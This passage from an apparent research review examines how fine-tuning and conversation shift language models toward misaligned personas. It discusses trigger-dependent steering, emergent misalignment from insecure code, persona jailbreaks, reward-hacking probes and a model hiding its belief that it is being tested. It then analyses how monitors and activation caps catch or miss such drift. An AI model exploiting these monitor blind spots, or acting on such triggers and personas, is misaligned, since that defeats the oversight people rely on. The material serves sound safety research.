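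Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a single vector, added at the last token of each prompt, to make Gemma choose risky options only when a trigger was present. Gemma almost always did this correctly on new examples of the same kind. They suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention query so that it attends to the trigger when there is one. Restoring the original queries removed the effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

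The context used in training seems to determine whether training changes the default character or creates one that needs a cue. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two small models four habits, such as always mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default. The larger this distance, the more the new habit stayed confined to its own prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3 4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. A habit learned under a prompt close to the default usually appeared under other prompts too.

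Context can partly cancel the effect of fine-tuning on a model's default behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B to accept harmful requests, it accepted all of them without a system prompt but only 26 per cent when a system prompt told it to refuse. The original model accepted none with that same system prompt. This would be expected if training and context both affect the same behaviour and their effects add together.

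### Recruiting a persona or damaging the ability to keep personas apart

Two accounts from 2026 differ on what emergent misalignment changes inside the model. Nadaf argues that fine-tuning draws on a persona the model already has. To find that persona before any fine-tuning, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B the same response twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one. The differences in activation defined a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four subjects, including code and sports.

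Training on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned, but removing these directions from the activations throughout training reduced that share to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf added the directions to the original model at increasing strengths, the share rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent. The directions overlapped with the model's Assistant direction, but removing only their component at right angles to it still prevented misalignment. Measuring only along the Assistant Axis could therefore miss part of the change.

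However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, and it may have prevented the broader change only by blocking that learning. The evidence also comes from one model, and other work casts doubt on the idea of a single misaligned persona. One finding does support the idea: Nadaf found that adapters for bad medical, financial and sports advice moved activations in nearly the same direction. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports an experiment on Olmo 3.1 32B in which removing a direction learned from insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. Different kinds of bad data may therefore activate different personas.

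Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages the machinery that keeps characters distinct. They asked models to answer questionnaires as 100 different personas, ten times per question. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Measure | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme ratings, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
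| Most extreme ratings, personality questionnaire | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Persona and moral question pairs, out of 3,000, whose repeated ratings differed by at least four points | 0 | 2 | 109 |

Three other model families also gave more extreme and less repeatable moral ratings after training on insecure code. The ratings were unstable even though Costa and Vicente sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds between two possible ratings by ten. Frequent changes between opposite ratings at this setting mean that the model gave them almost equal probability before this scaling. GPT-4o still got every answer right in a simple lookup task with the same answer format, so it had not simply stopped following instructions.

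Their internal evidence is weaker. In Qwen3 235B, they measured how many directions effectively carried the differences between 1,000 personas. After training on insecure code, this number was 10.5 per cent lower at the last layer than in the original model, a drop about seven percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two versions differed by only half a percentage point. Training also damaged the model in other ways, since the coherence of its ordinary answers fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 45.6 even after secure code.

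If training recruits an existing persona, a conversation might also move the same model towards that persona. Nadaf's steadily rising rates are consistent with a gradual shift, although each answer could still come entirely from one persona or the other. If training instead damages the boundaries between personas, the model may have fewer distinct personas to switch between, and its individual answers may become more erratic. A monitor could misclassify this as repeated switching.

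Costa and Vicente acknowledge that both processes could happen at once. One way to separate them would be to repeat Nadaf's removal during training and then give the model Costa and Vicente's questionnaires. If the answers were still extreme and unstable after the misalignment had gone, the damage would be a separate effect.

### From training steps to conversation turns

Change over training steps and change over conversation turns can have different shapes. In the earlier example, the log-odds of an out-of-character reply start at −6 and each user message adds 1. If every ten training steps raise the starting value by 1, a model trained for 40 steps starts at −2 and reaches zero after two messages instead of six. Training and conversation both change the log-odds gradually, but a user of the final model would see the character change almost at once.

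The same is true of a model with two stable states. In the earlier switch equation, the Assistant's position disappears when the push reaches −0.385. If fine-tuning adds a permanent push of −0.2, a conversation needs to add only −0.185 to cause the switch, but would then need +0.585 to bring the Assistant back. A gradual change during training could therefore make a sudden switch during conversation easier to cause and harder to reverse. An abrupt change during training could also leave a model that drifts slowly in every conversation.

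The same examples can have different effects in context and in fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Afonin and colleagues in which medical and security examples in the context made 2 to 17 per cent of answers misaligned. Insecure code had no such effect in context, but fine-tuning on it can cause broad misalignment in some models.

To connect the two time scales, researchers could test every checkpoint from one fine-tuning run with the same scripted conversation, which raises and then lowers the pressure on the Assistant. If training only adds a constant push, the points at which the model leaves the Assistant character and returns to it should both shift by the same amount between checkpoints. If the gap between those points widens, training has also made the new character more stable.

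## What a monitor on the Assistant Axis can catch

A company that runs a chat model can compute the model's projection on the Assistant Axis during every conversation. The simplest monitor would raise an alarm whenever the projection fell below a threshold. This alarm would be useful only if low projections correlate with harmful replies and the projection falls early enough for someone to act.

### How well position predicts harm

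Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether a reply's position on the Assistant Axis is linked to later harmful replies. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 openings. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as one about making a ransomware attack succeed, for a total of 1.21 million conversations. For each opening, they compared the first reply's projection onto the axis with the share of the 440 second replies that a judge model labelled harmful.

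The further the first reply lay from the Assistant, the more of the later replies tended to be harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The first reply's position therefore accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in harmful replies between openings. When the first reply was near the Assistant end, harmful replies were very rare. Far from that end, the rate depended on the role, as *angel* and *demon* showed earlier. A high projection is therefore stronger evidence that a conversation is safe than a low projection is that it is dangerous.

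A monitor has to judge single replies, for which the correlation would be much lower. Suppose the harm rates of the openings average 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each reply is either harmful or harmless, so the standard deviation across single replies is 40 points. A correlation of 0.45 with the harm rate would then correspond to a correlation of 0.45 × 10/40, or about 0.11, with whether a single reply is harmful.

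The role also stayed in the context for the second turn, so the experiment shows that an assigned character carries over to the next question. It doesn't show that a drop in the projection predicts harm several turns later when no role was assigned. The conversations about delusion and distress suggest that it can, but there are only a few.

### Which character has taken over

A monitor needs coordinates other than the Assistant Axis to distinguish an angel from a demon. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built such coordinates for deception and sycophancy. For deception, they had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. The first principal component of the resulting vectors separated the two groups cleanly, and the default assistant lay close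 to the honest characters.

They then trained probes to recognise deceptive or sycophantic replies in ten datasets. Probes using only the projections on the first three components usually did better on unfamiliar datasets than probes using the whole activation, though they sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset they were trained on. This suits a monitor, since users' conversations rarely resemble the training data. But the evidence comes from two small models, and several test sets had 40 examples or fewer. The sycophancy datasets also fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes trained on one transferred poorly to the other, so a single coordinate for sycophancy may miss some forms of it.

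A developer could use the Assistant Axis to detect a departure from the default persona, and coordinates like these to judge how much the departure matters. The fine-tuning monitor of Nghiem and colleagues, which combined seven trait directions, worked similarly.

### Activation capping

A developer can also act on the projection directly. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced, keeps the projection from falling below a value τ by changing the activation *h* at a given layer:

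*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds enough of the axis *v* to raise the projection to τ. In the earlier example, *v* was (0.8, 0.6), and a reply at (1, 3) projected to 2.6. With τ = 5, the minimum is −2.4, so the reply moves to (1, 3) + 2.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.92, 4.44), which projects to 5. The other reply that projected to 2.6, at (4, −1), moves to (5.92, 0.44).

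Both replies now project to 5, but they are exactly as far apart as before. Capping limits how far the model can move from the Assistant along one direction, but doesn't change how characters differ in other directions. Ordinary steering shifts every token by the same amount, including those already close to the Assistant. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses the clearer name "floor" for this kind of lower limit, and "cap" for an upper limit.

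To choose τ, Lu and colleagues took the projections of 912,000 default and role-played replies from their mapping experiment and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving capabilities. They also report that the Assistant's average projection is at about the 25th percentile. This is odd because most of the replies were to role prompts, and those should project lower than the Assistant's. The two statements would be consistent if the percentiles were counted from the Assistant end of the axis. When reusing the method, it would therefore be safer to check τ against the model's ordinary replies.

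Capping helped only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once. The best settings covered eight of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71). With these settings, harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent, although Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50 per cent in its own summary of the work.

Many jailbreaks still work with either figure. A 60 per cent reduction would leave success rates of 26 to 35 per cent, whereas the models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5 per cent of the questions without a jailbreak. The researchers also seem to have chosen the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks that produced the headline figure, so the reduction could be smaller on new ones.

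Capping did not noticeably lower performance on four capability tests, which covered instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), mathematics (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). Some settings raised the scores slightly.

The researchers also replayed their case studies with capping. Qwen no longer encouraged the user who believed the model was awakening. Both models still supported distressed users but suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The user's messages were the same as before, so the difference must come from the cap. But real users would have reacted to the new replies, and some might have pressed harder than the user in the script.

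### Role-play and warmth that users want

Many departures from the Assistant are harmless, and users ask for some of them. When a user wants a rough, ironic narrator, a cap might raise the projection but make the story worse. The traits least associated with the Assistant in Qwen include *dramatic* and *enigmatic*, which a novelist may well want.

The best evidence that capping preserves role-play is the conversation in which Qwen posed as a broker of insider information. With the cap on, Qwen still accepted the role, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This is expected geometrically, since the cap doesn't change activations along other directions. But this is only one conversation, and none of the four capability tests measures the quality of fiction. The test of emotional intelligence comes closest to measuring warmth, but a model could understand emotions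 well and still reply coldly.

Steering often has side effects of this kind. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering one behaviour significantly changed between 33 and 50 per cent of the other behaviours tested, depending on the model. Steering along random directions had almost no effect. Much of the change was in how elaborate or terse the answers were, so a user might experience it as a loss of warmth even when the content was the same.

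Capping should do less damage than constant steering because it acts only below τ. But if τ lies at the Assistant's average and ordinary replies vary evenly around it, capping would correct about half of them, although Anthropic describes it as leaving most behaviour untouched. Most of these corrections would be small. Raters could test whether readers would notice them by comparing capped and uncapped replies to requests for stories, role-play and comfort, without knowing which were which.

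The problem is clearer outside English. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's average default activation in 31 languages with the English cap in layers 46 to 53, and only English lay above it. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter the average default state, especially in languages with little text online. A monitor with the same threshold would flag a Swahili speaker's ordinary questions.

The direction transferred across languages better than the threshold did. Yoo and colleagues combined a role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages and steered Qwen towards the Assistant. At the strongest setting they report, the share of replies that clearly helped with the request fell from 51.1 to 22.9 per cent. The English axis reduced harm about as much as each language's own axis at that setting, so a developer could start with the English axis and set a separate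 threshold for each language.

### How much warning an alarm gives

A monitor's usefulness also depends on whether the persona changes gradually or suddenly. Suppose the Assistant's usual projection is 1, an alarm sounds when the average over a reply is 0.7 or lower, and replies become harmful at 0.4. If the projection starts at 1 in the first reply and falls by 0.1 a turn, the alarm sounds after the fourth reply, and the first harmful reply is the seventh. There is time to bring in a human reviewer or insert a reminder like the short exchange that restored the Assistant's manner in coding sessions. If the projection instead stays at 1 for six replies and drops to 0.4 in the seventh, the alarm sounds only after the harmful reply is complete.

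A monitor can detect drift even earlier by tracking the trend across replies. Suppose the projection falls by 0.03 a turn and each reply also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 is three standard deviations below normal, and the underlying projection takes ten turns to reach it. The average of the last five replies has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the same three-standard-deviation margin allows a threshold of 0.87, which the average reaches after seven turns.

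The same averaging makes a persona switch harder to catch. When the projection drops from 1 to 0.4 in one reply, the average of the last five is still 0.88, and the trend alarm misses the first harmful reply. A trend alarm would also miss a change at the very start of a session, which is where it often occurs in the coding sessions of *ContextEcho*. The baseline should come from other conversations, because an alarm that took it from the opening turns of such a session would treat the changed manner as normal.

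The monitor has to check the projection while the reply is being generated to catch a switch in time. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens and the projection drops from 1 to 0.4 after token 360. The average over the whole reply is 0.94, well above the alarm threshold, but a running average over the last 20 tokens falls to 0.7 after only ten tokens of the new persona. If the software holds back the latest 20 tokens, it can stop the reply before the user sees any of the change. Holding back tokens delays the reply slightly, and the short average is noisier because the projection varies from token to token even when the persona stays the same.

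Capping works without advance warning because it changes the activation before the model chooses the next token, so it can act on a sudden fall as well as a slow one. But it also acts on every false alarm, without a reviewer checking it first.

A developer could also check the user's message before the model replies, since the latest message predicts much of the next reply's position on the axis. The belief formula predicted the crossover point in experiments with example lists, so a monitor could in principle use such a formula to estimate how close a conversation is to that point while the replies still look normal. No one has shown that this works in natural conversations, where the evidence for a persona rises and falls.

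### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful drift is rare. The table below shows this for a monitor that checks 100,000 conversations and detects 90 per cent of the harmful ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags.

| Harmful conversations | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
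|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

These rates are per conversation, and frequent checks make them hard to achieve. If a monitor has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each reply and the errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm in about 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations with 15 replies. Checking every token gives it many more chances to be wrong. Requested role-play adds further false alarms, and these are systematic. For example, a monitor would repeatedly flag conversations in an app that offers a pirate character.

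A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Mahadik and Skapars note that developers mostly use cascades, in which a probe that needs little compute triggers a classifier that needs more. If the classifier confirms 90 per cent of the correct alarms in the second row of the table and 5 per cent of the false ones, 81 correct alarms and about 50 false ones remain. The cascade cannot recover conversations that the first monitor missed, so the first threshold has to be set to flag conversations fairly readily.

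Internal monitors should also have to beat simpler ones at the same false-alarm rate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) made this comparison for monitors that detect harmful requests in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 38 ways of reading activations in 15 models, on prompts reworded to differ from the training data. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. Readings taken just before the reply caught 44 per cent of harmful prompts, while the model's own refusals caught 32 per cent.

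However, the gain was largest for readings that closely tracked the model's decision to refuse. Some of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' phrase-matching had miscounted as answers. A monitor of this kind is least useful when a model is fully willing to comply, which is when a developer needs it most. Readings taken at the end of the user's request were more independent of that decision. But in every model tested, Latent Guard, an existing monitor that uses this position, ranked prompts by harm less accurately than a classifier based on word frequencies.

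A monitor on the Assistant Axis should also be compared with a classifier that reads only the text. Because the user's latest message predicts so much of the model's position on the axis, the classifier might raise many of the same alarms, and it would also work on closed models. The axis would be most valuable when the text looks ordinary but the projection is unusual.

### Internal monitors in late 2026

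Developers are working on internal monitors for other purposes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to detect misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss more.

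*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool for reading activations called the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

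A description could in principle be used to identify the character that has taken over, which a single projection cannot do. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent one could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods for this reason, and a monitor that must respond within seconds has less time for such checks.

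Other work targets specific behaviours. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to obtain a high score. Such probes can be useful without any account of persona, since the Assistant might cheat while its manner stays the same. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

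No one has published a trial of an Assistant Axis monitor on a frontier model. Lu and colleagues left real-time monitoring to future work. The closest thing to a working version is a public demonstration by Anthropic and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, which shows visitors the projection while they chat with a standard model and a capped one. A proper trial would run the monitor silently on real conversations, have people label the harmful replies without seeing the projections, and compare the monitor's alarms with those of a text classifier at the same false-alarm rate. It would also need to record how many turns or tokens before each harmful reply the alarm sounded, because an average detection rate would count drift caught early the same as a switch caught too late.
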